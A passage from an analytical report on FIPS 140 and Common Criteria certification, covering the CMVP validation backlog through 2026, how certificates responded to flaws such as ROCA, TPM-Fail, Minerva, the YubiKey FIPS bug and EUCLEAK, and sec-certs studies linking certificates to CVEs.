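| Pending Review | The file waits until its reviewers are free | CMVP |
| Review | Reviewers read the file and put their comments together | CMVP |
| Comment Resolution – Lab | The laboratory answers the comments and does more testing if necessary | Laboratory |
| Comment Resolution – CMVP | Reviewers check the answers | CMVP |
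| Finalization | Both sides make a last check, and the CMVP assigns a certificate number | CMVP and laboratory |

The comments can go back and forth several times, and a problem in the last check sends the file back to comment resolution. These definitions set no time limit for any stage. On 30 November 2026, a laboratory had been holding the comments on one Cisco router module since January, and a security key from the Swiss company Swissbit had been awaiting resubmission for a year. In both cases the laboratory had to act next, though it may have been waiting for the vendor.

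The list shows when a module entered its current stage, but not when the laboratory submitted it. A module marked "Review" since last week may have been submitted a month ago or a year ago, so measuring the whole wait requires copies of the list saved over time.

### A backlog older than the new standard

The backlog predates the switch from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3. NIST dated its notice of a "significant backlog" 17 September 2020, and the CMVP began accepting submissions under the new standard on 22 September. In conference slides from about 2017, French and Cawthra already called the pending stage "the queue" and said that fees were paying for two contractors and for automation that would free up reviewers.

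The switch from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 probably made the backlog worse. The CMVP stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 modules in steps between September 2021 and April 2022, and its reviewers had to apply an unfamiliar standard to everything submitted afterwards. NIST (2022) was still posting the backlog notice that June, along with advice to use modules already on the active list. That advice kept agencies compliant but steered them towards older products. According to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by early 2024, about two years after the CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules for review.

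In February 2024 the CMVP announced that modules submitted before 1 January 2024 could bypass the queue with an interim certificate, which lasts two years instead of five. It began issuing these on 6 June 2024. The shorter term suggests that NIST was accepting less scrutiny to issue certificates faster. A vendor who wants to stay on the active list has to get a full certificate later, so one module may need two submissions.

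Accounts differ on whether the interim option worked. In April 2026, NIST wrote that it had "greatly ramped up processing". Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, reported that it hadn't significantly shortened timelines. Lawlor is president of Lightship Security, a testing laboratory, so he sees the wait from the vendor's side. Both could be right, since the interim option produced certificates for old files but did not directly help vendors who submitted in 2025.

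The backlog was still large in September 2025, with 236 modules in process and 243 under test at laboratories, according to Lawlor's other figures. He estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme, and he counted 7 validations in August and September together. At 3.5 a month, the CMVP would have needed more than five years to clear the modules in process, without accepting any new submissions.

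The CMVP then told laboratories that it would do expedited, "focused" reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. At the same time, a US government shutdown sent home the administrative staff who process fees, though the reviewers kept working. This held up new submissions, which can't leave the payment stage until NIST's billing office has the money.

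### How much of the wait was work

The site sec-certs keeps daily copies of the list, which can be used to reconstruct a module's path. The table shows how many days each of five modules spent at each stage. NIST renamed some stages in March 2026, and the figures combine the time recorded under the old and new names.

| Module | Joined the list | Waiting for a reviewer | In review | In comments | Total to finalization |
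|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google storage encryption module (FIPS 140-2) | June 2021 | 181 | 47 | 84 | 312 |
| Rocky Linux GnuTLS library | February 2025 | 274, and still waiting | | | |
| AWS Nitro card security engine | May 2025 | 329 | 25 | 23 | 377 |
| Intel FNIC control-plane module | June 2025 | 250 | 50 | 41 | 341 |
| TuxCare GnuTLS library | September 2025 | 212 | 25 | Unfinished in May 2026 | |

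The sec-certs history of the AWS module is the clearest case of a module spending most of its time on the list waiting. It waited nearly eleven months for a reviewer, who then finished in 25 days, and the laboratory and the CMVP settled the comments in another 23. Waiting therefore made up about 87% of its time on the list. The share was 73% for the Intel module and 58% for Google's module, according to its sec-certs entry from 2021.

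Five modules are too few for an average, and they are not a random sample. The Google module's record is also unreliable after May 2022, because the same name recurs for other submissions. But the pattern is consistent. Reviews took no longer in 2026 than in 2021, but the wait for a reviewer grew. A shortage of reviewers would explain this. The rule that each version needs its own review is a less likely explanation, since it was the same in both years.

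The histories also show that the CMVP missed its first target, a six-month queue by December 2025. The AWS and TuxCare modules got reviewers only in April 2026, after waiting eleven and seven months respectively. Both would have got reviewers sooner if the CMVP had met the target.

### The queue in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, the wait for a reviewer had nearly gone. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) preserves the list of 10 August, with 217 modules in process. On 30 November, NIST (2026) had 181. A few vendors keep their modules' names off the list, so only the named ones can be sorted by stage:

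| Stage | 10 August 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Pending Resubmission | 23 | 13 |
| Pending Review | 19 | 13 |
| Review | 45 | 69 |
| Comment Resolution – Lab | 83 | 52 |
| Comment Resolution – CMVP | 27 | 19 |
| Finalization | 5 | 3 |
| All named modules | 204 | 172 |

Nine of the 13 modules pending review in November had entered that stage since late October. The other four are all solid-state drives from the SK hynix group, and the oldest had been pending since August 2025. Every other module that was pending in August had moved on, including a radio module from Silvus Technologies that went from pending review on 10 August to finalization by 25 November. Something specific to the SK hynix drives is therefore probably delaying them.

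The target of no queue by mid-2026 was therefore roughly met, but the fall in the total makes the CMVP's progress look slightly better than it was. Files that laboratories had to act on fell from 106 to 65, while files that the CMVP had to act on rose from 91 to 101, because the review stage grew by more than the other stages shrank. Half of the 69 modules in review had been there for five weeks or less, which is reasonable, but 20 had been there for two months or more. The finished reviews in the table above took 25 to 50 days, so some of the old queue may have moved into the review stage.

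Certificate numbers can also be used to estimate how quickly the CMVP issues certificates, since NIST appears to assign them in order. According to sec-certs' *EXP1000 Hardware Security Module*, number 4086 dates from 30 November 2021. EnQuanta (2026), a software vendor, received number 5312 on 5 June 2026. By the start of December, the numbers had reached at least 5601, which is listed in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). The CMVP therefore issued about 23 certificates a month over the first four and a half years and almost 50 a month over the next six months.

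In a steady queue, the average time a file spends waiting and under review equals the number of files in the queue divided by the number that leave each month. With 236 files and 23 certificates a month, the average is about ten months, close to the 11 or 12 months that the Intel and AWS modules took. With 181 files and 50 certificates a month, it is a little under four months. The true figure may be higher, because the queue is not really steady and some new certificate numbers go to rebranded copies of modules that the CMVP has already reviewed.

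There is no sign of a hiring drive to explain the increase. Lawlor described a growing programme with shrinking resources, and the expedited reviews were the only new measure he reported. If about 15 people really doubled their output in a year, they probably did it mostly by reading less of each file. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily bad, because a long checklist for a simple software library may well have been a waste of time. But a flaw that a shorter review misses may take years to surface, so it is too early to tell from the records what the faster reviews missed.

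#### Why older estimates are out of date

In October 2025, Lawlor estimated 13 to 15 months for a Level 1 validation on one slide and about a year on another. Those estimates were realistic at the time but are too long for a module submitted now. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, was released in April 2025. Lightship Security (2025), OpenSSL's laboratory, announced in October that it had submitted version 3.5.4 to the CMVP. Hurst dates the certificate, which covers version 3.5.9, to November 2026. If this was the same submission with corrected code, the vendor and laboratory took 6 months and the CMVP stage took 13, for a total of 19 months.

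OpenSSL entered the queue when the backlog was near its worst, so the 13 months it took are a poor guide to how long a file that arrives in December 2026 will take. A better estimate for that file would be four months for the CMVP stage, plus the laboratory's time.

### What the lists leave out

On 28 November 2026, NIST's list of modules under test had 226 entries (NIST 2026). About 100 had been there for more than a year, including 31 since 2024. Several components of the 2024 version of Windows 11 had been listed since April 2025. Lawlor estimates that testing a Level 1 module takes two to four months. The rest of the time is presumably lost to missing documents, failed tests, design changes and vendors with other priorities. Some entries may be abandoned projects, since NIST describes the list as a marketing service and doesn't know when any report will arrive.

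Now that the CMVP's queue is much shorter, the laboratory stage is probably the longest for many vendors. If the laboratories submitted all 226 modules at once, the queue would grow again, and the CMVP would need four to five months to process them at its recent pace.

Waiting for a separate entropy certificate can also delay a module. Geomys, the company that maintains the encryption module for the Go programming language, had finished algorithm and functional tests for one version but couldn't submit the report until the CMVP issued that certificate. The list of modules in process doesn't show that delay.

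Hurst points out that after the certificate is issued, a company whose product uses OpenSSL still has to spend time packaging the validated version and testing it in the product. If the company built the library into its own program file, the customer can't update the library separately and has to wait for a new build.

#### Estimating the wait for a security fix

The CMVP doesn't publish how long the CVE route takes, which is the most important omission for newly found flaws. Each certificate's validation history gives the date, type and laboratory of each validation, so someone could compare the date the CMVP added a repaired version with the date the vendor released it. No published study appears to have done this.

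A rough estimate has to come from the other routes. Reviewers took 25 to 50 days to read a complete submission, and comments took another 23 to 41 days in the two FIPS 140-3 cases that finished. A CVE submission is much smaller, so if it doesn't wait behind other work, one or two months at the CMVP seems plausible, after a few weeks at the laboratory. A bank that installed a KV-7 patch on the day of its release would then run uncertified firmware for about two or three months. This is a guess from a handful of other cases, and slow paperwork by the vendor could easily double the time.

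#### The wait that more reviewers can't remove

Based on the same figures, a module that goes through every step takes three and a half to seven months, even with no waiting. Testing takes two to four months, and review and comments take about one and a half to three. A vendor that releases firmware every six weeks would have published two to five newer versions by then.

Staffing therefore explains most of the extreme delay from 2020 to 2025, and supporters of version-bound certification are right that the worst figures aren't evidence against the rule. But the rule causes the remaining delay, which is tolerable for a smart card with one firmware release a year and quite bad for a product that changes every month.

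### The end of FIPS 140-2 and of the interim certificates

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to become historical on 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gave advice on what that date meant for procurement and existing systems. NIST had advised agencies to keep using their old modules until FIPS 140-3 replacements became available.

The cut-off left buyers of new systems with a shorter list of active modules. In April, NIST counted over 1,000 under both standards. In December, Hurst's collection of public records contained 854 FIPS 140-3 modules, and some of their certificates may have lapsed. If the collection is complete, the active list is smaller than it was in April, even though the CMVP worked unusually fast for months. It would have been far smaller if the CMVP had kept its autumn 2025 pace.

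Anyone who needs a particular feature has fewer choices. Only 23 of Hurst's 854 records cover ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two new algorithms that NIST approved to resist future quantum computers. Six of the eight software certificates that cover ML-DSA date from November 2026. OpenSSL has offered both algorithms to ordinary users since April 2025, so a rule meant to protect federal data delayed agencies' move to stronger cryptography by more than a year.

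By October 2025, according to Lawlor, vendors could no longer submit revalidations of FIPS 140-2 modules. If that included security fixes, a vendor who found a flaw that month could release a patch but couldn't add the patched version to the old certificate, which would stay active for nearly another year.

Interim certificates began to expire at about the same time. The earliest were issued in June 2024 and expired in June 2026. The Intel and AWS modules submitted in May or June 2025 took 11 to 12 months to validate, so a vendor who wanted no gap had to submit the full validation well before the interim certificate expired. Vendors who waited until 2026 to start probably had a gap. There is no published count of how many interim certificates lapsed or were replaced in time. Somebody could make one from Hurst's records, or the sec-certs copies, by checking which two-year certificates have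 a five-year successor.

Fast reviews in 2026 may have spared many of these vendors. But the interim scheme only postponed part of the 2024 workload to 2025 and 2026. The expedited reviews could prove the better remedy if they find the flaws that matter.

### What automation can shorten

NIST already automates one part of validation, algorithm testing. A laboratory can send a module's results on standard test inputs to a NIST server, which checks whether each algorithm gives the right answers. The Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Project (ACMVP) aims to extend this automation to the rest of the test report.

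The first requirement is a report that software can read. NIST's *SP 800-140B* page offers laboratories a structured format for describing a module. A program could then confirm, for example, that every algorithm named in the module's security policy has a test certificate, which a reviewer would otherwise check line by line. Lawlor describes work on the test evidence, the protocol for sending it, and the research infrastructure. In October 2025, pilots were under way for standard data formats, an interface for direct submission, and automated processing of comment rounds. He still called the project a prototype.

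There is little public evidence of progress since then. *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*, from atsec, another testing laboratory, reports that a demonstration server was running by May 2025 and that NIST had released CSWP 37B, a draft white paper on the project, for comment. It also reports that NIST accelerated the timeline after personnel changes. ThreatCluster's *NIST Modernizes Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an aggregator's summary, adds that a draft practice guide, SP 1800-40, was open for comment until 1 June 2026. None of these sources gives a measurement of the time saved. In April 2026, NIST still wrote that automated processing "will reduce the backlog", much as French and Cawthra had hoped nine years earlier.

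If the project succeeds, software could do the completeness checks, compare a new report with the last one, and return simple comments within minutes instead of weeks. That would help most with revalidations, where much of the evidence repeats. The project also aims to connect with vendors' build systems, so the KV-7's vendor could produce regression results for each release as it compiles the code.

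People would still have to read the source code and decide whether the design meets the requirements. For hardware modules at Levels 2 to 4, someone also has to try to open the case, sometimes after the module has been shipped across the world. Automated tests check only for problems their developers thought of, so they could miss a flaw like the timing leak in the KV-7's faster signing routine.

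## What happened to certificates when certified chips proved flawed

Faster reviews help a bank only if the certificate it relies on also changes when somebody finds a flaw. A common complaint is that certificates change too late to matter, because a broken chip keeps its certificate for months and owners have repaired the chip or learned to live with the flaw by the time an authority acts. Five well-known cases from 2017 to 2024 allow a rough test of this complaint.

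These cases are famous because the flaws were serious and the products had certificates, so they don't show how often certified chips fail. Laboratories also don't normally publish the flaws they find during an evaluation, which vendors can fix before selling the chip. The cases can still give some idea of how vendors and authorities behave once a flaw in a certified chip becomes known.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

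Infineon, a German chip maker, supplies a library of cryptographic software for its security chips. One function generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and signing that depends on secret prime numbers. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime, which gave the keys a recognisable structure. In 2017 a team from Czechia, the UK and Italy showed that an attacker could use that structure to calculate the private key from the public one, a flaw they called ROCA.

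The attacker didn't need to touch the card. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, estimated that breaking one 2048-bit key would take no more than $40,300 and 17 days on 1,000 rented machines. SecurityWeek reported that researchers soon showed it could be done faster, and that millions of products were affected.

The flaw had been in certified products for years. *ROCA*, the web page of the Czech research group CRoCS, dates it to 2012 or earlier in devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL 5+ certificates (the plus sign means that the evaluation included some requirements beyond that level). Infineon's chips for PCs had EAL 4+. The certification body was Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Infineon writes in *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that it began to use Fast Prime around 2010, after thorough reviews,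 and that nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. That is believable, because the problem was in the mathematics of the shortcut. A laboratory that checked whether the function produced real primes, and whether the chip leaked them while it worked, would probably have found nothing wrong.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in the first week of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing, according to Entrust's *Impact of ROCA on SSL* (2017). By October, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates or guidance, and Infineon had written a new version of the function with the researchers, its customers and BSI. Infineon said it was rolling out the new function while it was still being certified, according to eeNews Europe's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*.

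BSI therefore knew of the flaw before the public did. It is unclear what BSI did with the old certificates. If they stayed in force until October, a buyer who checked the list that summer would have found a certificate for a key generator that both the vendor and the certification body knew to be broken. Leaving a certificate in place can be reasonable, because withdrawing it tells attackers which chip to examine before owners have a fix, but a company choosing a chip supplier that summer had no way of knowing about the flaw.

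An update to the library also couldn't repair existing keys, so owners had to replace them. The flaw affected 750,000 Estonian identity cards, according to a headline cited in RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017). On 3 November 2017 the Estonian authorities blocked the vulnerable cards and began to issue new certificates for them, according to *ROCA* (2017), a blog post on anarc.at. These certificates are electronic documents that tie a citizen to a key, and are unrelated to the chip's security certificate. Officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

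The block came 18 days after publication and nearly nine months after Infineon learned of the flaw. The Estonian state, which had issued the cards, made the decision itself.

### TPM-Fail and Minerva

The next two cases concern ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method. It needs a fresh secret number for each signature, and an attacker who learns a little about enough of these numbers can work out the private key. A chip can leak that information if some signatures take slightly longer than others.

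In November 2019, Moghimi and colleagues published *TPM-FAIL*, a study of Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which are chips or firmware that store a computer's keys and help check that it has started properly. The researchers timed how long several TPMs took to produce signatures and recovered private keys from two of them, a chip made by STMicroelectronics and Intel's firmware version. Intel processors have supported the firmware version since 2013, according to the researchers' summary, *TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks*, though the flaw may be newer. The attack also worked remotely over fast networks, according to Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019).

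The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 4+ and a FIPS 140-2 certificate at Level 2, and Intel's version had a FIPS 140-2 certificate. The STMicroelectronics chip's protection profile explicitly covered timing attacks, so a gap in the requirements does not explain why certification missed the flaw. The researchers concluded that such testing "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for" (quoted in inks, *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks*, 2019). One possible reason is that the attack on this chip needed just under 40,000 signatures, and a laboratory with a limited budget may have stopped earlier.

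Both companies issued fixes that November. Intel's TPM is firmware, so a computer maker can send owners a new version. It is less clear how many STMicroelectronics chips already in laptops could be updated, or whether the authorities changed either product's certificates.

Minerva, from the same year, is a similar leak in smart cards. In *Minerva*, Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues found it in a widely used Atmel chip with a FIPS 140-2 certificate and in five software libraries. The Athena IDProtect card they tested had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 4+, according to the Pwnie Awards, which honour security research. The researchers believe cards from three other brands also have the flaw, because all of them share the same signing component.

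Böck's *Elliptic curve implementations vulnerable to Minerva timing attack* quotes the researchers' explanation of how certified chips could fail this way, which is that FIPS 140-2 did not require side-channel testing. CRoCS's *Minerva* traces the leak to an Atmel software toolbox with a French Common Criteria certificate numbered 2009/11, so the certified code was probably about ten years old when the flaw came out. According to *CVE-2019-15809*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the toolbox had two signing functions, one described as "fast" and one as "secure", and the card makers had used the fast one.

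The toolbox's evaluators may therefore have done their job. A card developer then picked the wrong function from it, and the finished card's evaluators didn't notice or didn't object. This is the usual weak point of composite products, where each laboratory can reasonably assume that another has checked the connection between the parts. It is unclear whether anybody repaired these cards or withdrew their certificates.

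Minerva also made it easier to attack the chips from the earlier TPM-Fail study, though the chips themselves hadn't changed. Its method needed only about 900 signatures from the TPM-Fail data, instead of about 40,000.

### The YubiKey FIPS replacement

Yubico's YubiKey is a small security key that people plug into a computer to log in. The company sold a FIPS version for buyers who need certified cryptography, and thousands of US federal employees used it every day, according to Engadget's *Yubico recalls government-grade security keys due to bug* (2019).

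In mid-March 2019 Yubico found that the first random values these keys produced after powering up were partly predictable. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), the effect on RSA keys was small, but some ECDSA signatures were much weaker, and an attacker who collected several of them might be able to reconstruct the private key. Yubico had seen no evidence of an attack.

FIPS 140 requires a module to test itself when it starts. Yubico's firmware left data from those self-tests in the memory that held its random values, and the key then used that data as if it were random. Yubico's other products didn't have the flaw, so a programming error in a feature that certification required made the certified key less secure than the ordinary one. Conformance testing was poorly suited to finding the error because the random-number generator itself worked and only its first outputs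 after power-up were bad.

Yubico blocks firmware changes on its keys, so those already sold could not be updated. The company released firmware 4.4.5 on 30 April, put it in all new FIPS keys from that day, and ran a programme to replace the old ones. In the public advisory on 13 June, it estimated that it had replaced or was replacing most of the affected keys. It also told customers that the certification of both flawed versions, 4.4.2 and 4.4.4, had been revoked, but gave no date for the revocation.

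Sources conflict on whether Yubico waited for certification before shipping the fix. TechTarget, a trade publication, reported that NIST certified 4.4.5 on 30 April, the day Yubico began to ship it. That would suggest that Yubico held the fix until the certificate was ready, and that the whole process took about six weeks. But Yubico's advisory, dated 13 June, describes 4.4.5 as still "undergoing FIPS certification". If that is correct, federal agencies received uncertified replacements for at least six weeks. Yubico's statement is probably the better evidence, although it may have been out of date. The validation history in the CMVP's public entry should settle the question.

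Yubico submitted the new version under "Scenario 3" of the old FIPS 140-2 guidance, a rough predecessor of today's update route. The current CVE route is meant for this kind of repair.

This case is also some evidence against the fear that vendors will hide flaws to avoid losing a certificate. Yubico found the problem itself, lost its certification and still published a detailed account. But Yubico is only one company, and its government customers would have been furious to find out some other way.

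### EUCLEAK

In early September 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roche described another ECDSA leak, this time in Infineon's library. One step of the signing calculation varied in duration, which let an attacker recover the key. Unlike ROCA, the attack required physical possession of the device, expensive equipment, special software and considerable skill.

The library was in many products. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* lists four Yubico product lines, including the popular YubiKey 5 Series and the YubiHSM 2, a device for servers. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) adds the company's iShield Key 1 with firmware older than 3.35.0. Infineon's own TPMs also had the flaw.

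German readers worried about their identity cards, which use Infineon chips from the affected family. Heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that BSI investigated and announced that the cards were safe, because German official documents use other software instead of Infineon's cryptographic library. An owner could not judge the risk from the chip's certificate alone. The same was true of Minerva, where cards became unsafe because their makers had chosen the wrong function from a certified toolbox.

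BSI told heise online, for its article *EUCLEAK*, that it had issued three new certificates to cover updated firmware for the TPMs. The first is dated 2 October 2024, about four weeks after Roche's publication. An evaluation normally takes much longer, so Infineon and its laboratory had probably started well before the flaw became public.

The three new certificates state a vulnerability-analysis level of AVA_VAN.4. According to BSI (2024), the first was issued after the product's fifth recertification. If the earlier versions contained the same signing code, one certification and four recertifications had missed the leak. Recertification reuses earlier results, so the laboratory may not have looked closely at that code each time. Reuse makes the EU system's graded reviews cheap, but if the first evaluator misses something, later evaluators may miss it too.

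BSI told heise online that it was still analysing other products based on Infineon's chips. It said owners could update some devices, while others might need "risk management", which means keeping the flawed device and limiting who can get near it.

### The order of events

| Case | Certificates held | Vendor learned of flaw | Flaw public | Protection for owners | Old certificate | Repaired version certified |
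|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Common Criteria EAL 5+ (smart card chips) and EAL 4+ (TPMs); FIPS 140-2 | Early February 2017 | 16 October 2017 | Updates from PC makers by October; Estonia blocked its cards on 3 November | Unclear | In progress in October 2017 |
| TPM-Fail | EAL 4+ (STMicroelectronics); FIPS 140-2 (both) | Unclear | 12 November 2019 | Fixes in November 2019 | Unclear | Unclear |
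| Minerva | EAL 4+ (card); 2009 certificate (toolbox); FIPS 140-2 (chip) | Unclear | 2019 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| YubiKey FIPS | FIPS 140-2 | Mid-March 2019 | 13 June 2019 | Replacement keys with new firmware from 30 April | Revoked by 13 June | 30 April 2019 or after 13 June (sources conflict) |
| EUCLEAK | EAL 4+ with AVA_VAN.4 (TPMs) | Before September 2024 | Early September 2024 | New TPM firmware; no update for YubiKeys already sold | Unclear | 2, 9 and 14 October 2024 |

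(The 9 October date is an inference. sec-certs records that this certificate is valid until 8 October 2029, and BSI normally issues them for five years.)

The column for the old certificates is the least complete. Yubico told customers directly that its certification was gone. Buyers of the other products would have to look up each certificate on the authority's list, and would need saved copies of the list to find out when the status changed.

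Where the order is known, owners got help before any change to the certificate could warn them. Yubico was already shipping new keys when it announced the revocation, and PC makers had updates ready before Infineon's new function was certified. Everyone who learned of these flaws heard about them from a researcher, a vendor or the press. The available evidence therefore supports the complaint that certificates are updated too slowly. The delay matters little to owners who read security advisories, but it matters more to buyers who choose a chip by checking that it is on the certified list.

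The recertifications after EUCLEAK were fast, but a buyer could easily have missed the reason for them. According to sec-certs, which copies BSI's entries, BSI described the third TPM certificate as covering only new firmware versions, "including optimizations and bugfixes". The owner of an older TPM could not learn from that phrase that its signing key may be at risk. Certification bodies could make the lists far more useful, with almost no effort, by adding a flaw's CVE number to the public entry once the flaw is public.

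If TechTarget's date is right, certification may have delayed the YubiKey repair, but only by a few weeks. Infineon's 2017 repair didn't wait for certification. None of the five cases clearly left owners without a finished fix for months because an authority hadn't approved it. This is weak evidence because these flaws were famous. An authority is likely to hurry when newspapers are writing about a chip, while a vendor with an obscure bug may have to wait its usual turn.

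### Owners whose devices could not take an update

Permanently blocking firmware updates prevents attackers from replacing a device's firmware, but it also makes any firmware flaw as permanent as a flaw in the silicon. Yubico blocks updates to its keys this way by setting fuses in the chip. After EUCLEAK, it cited security concerns as its reason for not planning a firmware update.

In 2019 Yubico offered replacements for all affected FIPS keys and contacted many of their owners itself. But in 2024 it told heise online that it would decide on replacements case by case, and individual owners told heise that the company had turned them down. Yubico considered the risk low. New keys were safe from the attack because Yubico had already moved to its own cryptographic library.

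Revocation may explain part of the difference. A federal agency with revoked keys has to do something about them, and would have billed Yubico or at least complained. Nobody appears to have revoked anything over the YubiKeys in 2024, and private owners had little leverage, whether or not their keys were certified. But EUCLEAK was also much harder to exploit, since the attacker needed physical possession of the key, and it probably affected far more keys. Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes. If revocation did push Yubico to replace keys, that would be a better argument for acting on certificates than their value as a warning.

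Owners could sometimes avoid the flawed function. ROCA affected only RSA keys that the chip generated itself. Yubico told owners of the older YubiKey 4 in *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017) that elliptic-curve keys were safe, so they could keep the device and switch to those keys if the services they logged in to accepted them. Estonia did something similar on a larger scale, blocking and renewing the certificates without having to give up electronic identity.

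### Would another kind of review have found the flaws?

Four of the five flaws affected ECDSA signatures, and three of those four were timing leaks. After TPM-Fail and Minerva in 2019, every evaluator of a signing chip had a good reason to test for timing leaks. EUCLEAK, a timing leak in a product that laboratories had examined repeatedly, became public five years later. It was harder to detect because it required physical measurements, but AVA_VAN.4 is supposed to cover attackers with more than basic means.

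Reviewing each release, as the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme does, might not have worked better. If a vendor had paid only for a source-code review, it might have missed all three timing leaks. A careful reader of the code could have noticed the leftover test data in the YubiKey, which was an ordinary programming mistake. ROCA would probably have passed any review that didn't include a specialist in number theory.

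An audit of the vendor's process would not have found the flaws directly either, but some companies' processes worked better than others. Yubico found its own mistake and had new firmware in about six weeks, while outsiders found both of Infineon's flaws. On this evidence, it seems useful for a certificate to cover how a vendor searches for flaws after release, in addition to the test of one version. It would still be a mistake to drop the laboratory test because of these cases, since we can't tell from them how many other flaws the laboratories caught.

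### The certificates in 2025 and 2026

BSI (2026) has since certified Infineon's TPM firmware 15.25, the successor to the first repaired version, 15.24. But sec-certs' list of related certificates also includes one from 2025 for the older versions 15.20, 15.21 and 15.22. This is surprising because those versions came before the repair, and BSI had told heise online about new certificates for updated software. The 2025 certificate may exclude the leaking function or require owners to avoid it, or BSI may have decided that the attack was too difficult to count at that level. The security target should explain why. A buyer who preferred the newest certificate could have got older firmware in 2025 than a buyer who chose the 2024 certificate.

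Something similar may have happened with a family of Infineon smart card controllers. In July 2025, BSI (2025) recertified it at EAL 6+ until July 2030, with four versions of the library that handles RSA and elliptic curves. The manuals for the three older versions are dated 16 August 2024, about three weeks before Roche's publication, and the manual for the newest is from November 2024. The timing may be a coincidence, and it is unclear whether EUCLEAK affected this family. BSI reports that no attack of high potential succeeded, provided that customers apply all the measures Infineon requires. A card maker can follow the manuals, but the bank that buys the card can't easily check that it did.

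In the same report, BSI reserves the right to revoke the certificate, especially if an exploitable flaw becomes known, and requires Infineon to report flaws immediately. For users who rely on up-to-date results, it recommends but doesn't require regular reassessment, for example every year. These terms come from Germany's national scheme, which also covered the 2024 TPM certificates.

Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx*, a data sheet from November 2024, lists the new Common Criteria certificate of 2 October 2024 for the same TPM line next to a US FIPS 140-2 certificate of 24 October 2022. The CMVP may have added the repaired firmware to the US certificate later, but a customer can't tell from the two dates whether it did.

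Newer Infineon chips are moving to the EU scheme. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026) certifies an Infineon controller at AVA_VAN.5. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in that controller, the certification body will have to apply the EUCC rules on suspension and withdrawal, and ENISA will have to publish the certificate's status. That should at least make the outcome easier to look up than it is for ROCA or EUCLEAK.

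## What studies of certificate records show about flaws and updates

A buyer can't judge from five famous flaws how often certified products fail, or whether stricter evaluation makes failure less likely. Researchers at Masaryk University in Brno, some of whom helped discover ROCA and Minerva, have looked for answers in the certification documents. They built sec-certs, the project that also archives the CMVP's queue.

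In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) describe a program that downloads the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate, converts the PDFs to text, and searches the text with 472 patterns for items such as certificate numbers, algorithms and laboratory names. They ran it on 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones, whose validity had ended. The collection had grown to 6,788 certificates by 24 August 2026, according to sec-certs' *Data*.

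The program also reads FIPS 140 documents, and the sec-certs page for that standard listed 5,486 certificates on the same day. But the group's analysis of flaws covers only the Common Criteria, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent for the CMVP. *Do security certification schemes improve security?* (Janovsky, 2022) reports that an earlier team had to review 1,411 FIPS certificates to find which modules used one insecure method of generating random numbers.

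### Matching certificates to known flaws

The US National Vulnerability Database lists the vendor, name and version of the products affected by each CVE. Those entries have no official link to certificates, so the program compares them with certificate titles. It accepts a match only if the vendor is identical, the main version numbers agree and the wording is similar enough. A certificate for version 3.2.1 of the hypothetical KV-7 payment card could match a database entry for version 3.2 but not one for 3.3.

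Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates and judged 89% of the matches correct. They had tuned the program to avoid false matches, so it misses some true ones. It found a database entry of any kind for only 684 certificates, or 13%, so the lack of a recorded flaw for the other 87% is very weak evidence that those products have none.

About 7% of the certificates in the collection (362) had at least one known flaw, and 3,114 CVEs affected them. The 7% is a lower bound. The share was 53% among the 684 certificates with a database entry, but that is probably too high for all products, because products often enter the database only when somebody reports a flaw in them.

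The matching rules also strongly affect the count of flawed certificates. In 2022, Janovsky reported 616 flawed certificates out of 4,892, also with 89% accuracy. A year later, the collection was larger but the count was 41% lower.

The biggest gap concerns smartcards and security chips, which are about a third of all certificates. The program linked them to only two flaws, ROCA and one in a chip used in Google's Titan security key. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the smartcard industry doesn't mainly report flaws through the CVE catalogue, so they left smartcards out of their statistics on timing and evaluation levels. Those statistics therefore describe products such as firewalls and operating systems better than a card like the KV-7.

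### When flaws become public

About 41% of the flaws became public before the product was certified and 59% after. About 40% became public while the certificate was valid, so the rest of the 59% presumably came out after it had ended.

The 41% doesn't prove that laboratories passed products with known flaws, because a vendor may have patched the flaw in the version it submitted, and the public documents don't list such patches. But at least one product was certified with known flaws. A maintenance update three years later fixed three CVEs that had been public before certification.

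Published flaws rarely seem to end a certificate early. The researchers found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of them had a matching CVE. This fits what happened after ROCA and EUCLEAK, though the program may again have missed some flaws.

Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, were the most common flaw, followed by failures to check input. The mix of flaws resembles that in open-source software, but this doesn't show whether certified products have fewer of them.

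### Do stricter evaluations go with fewer flaws?

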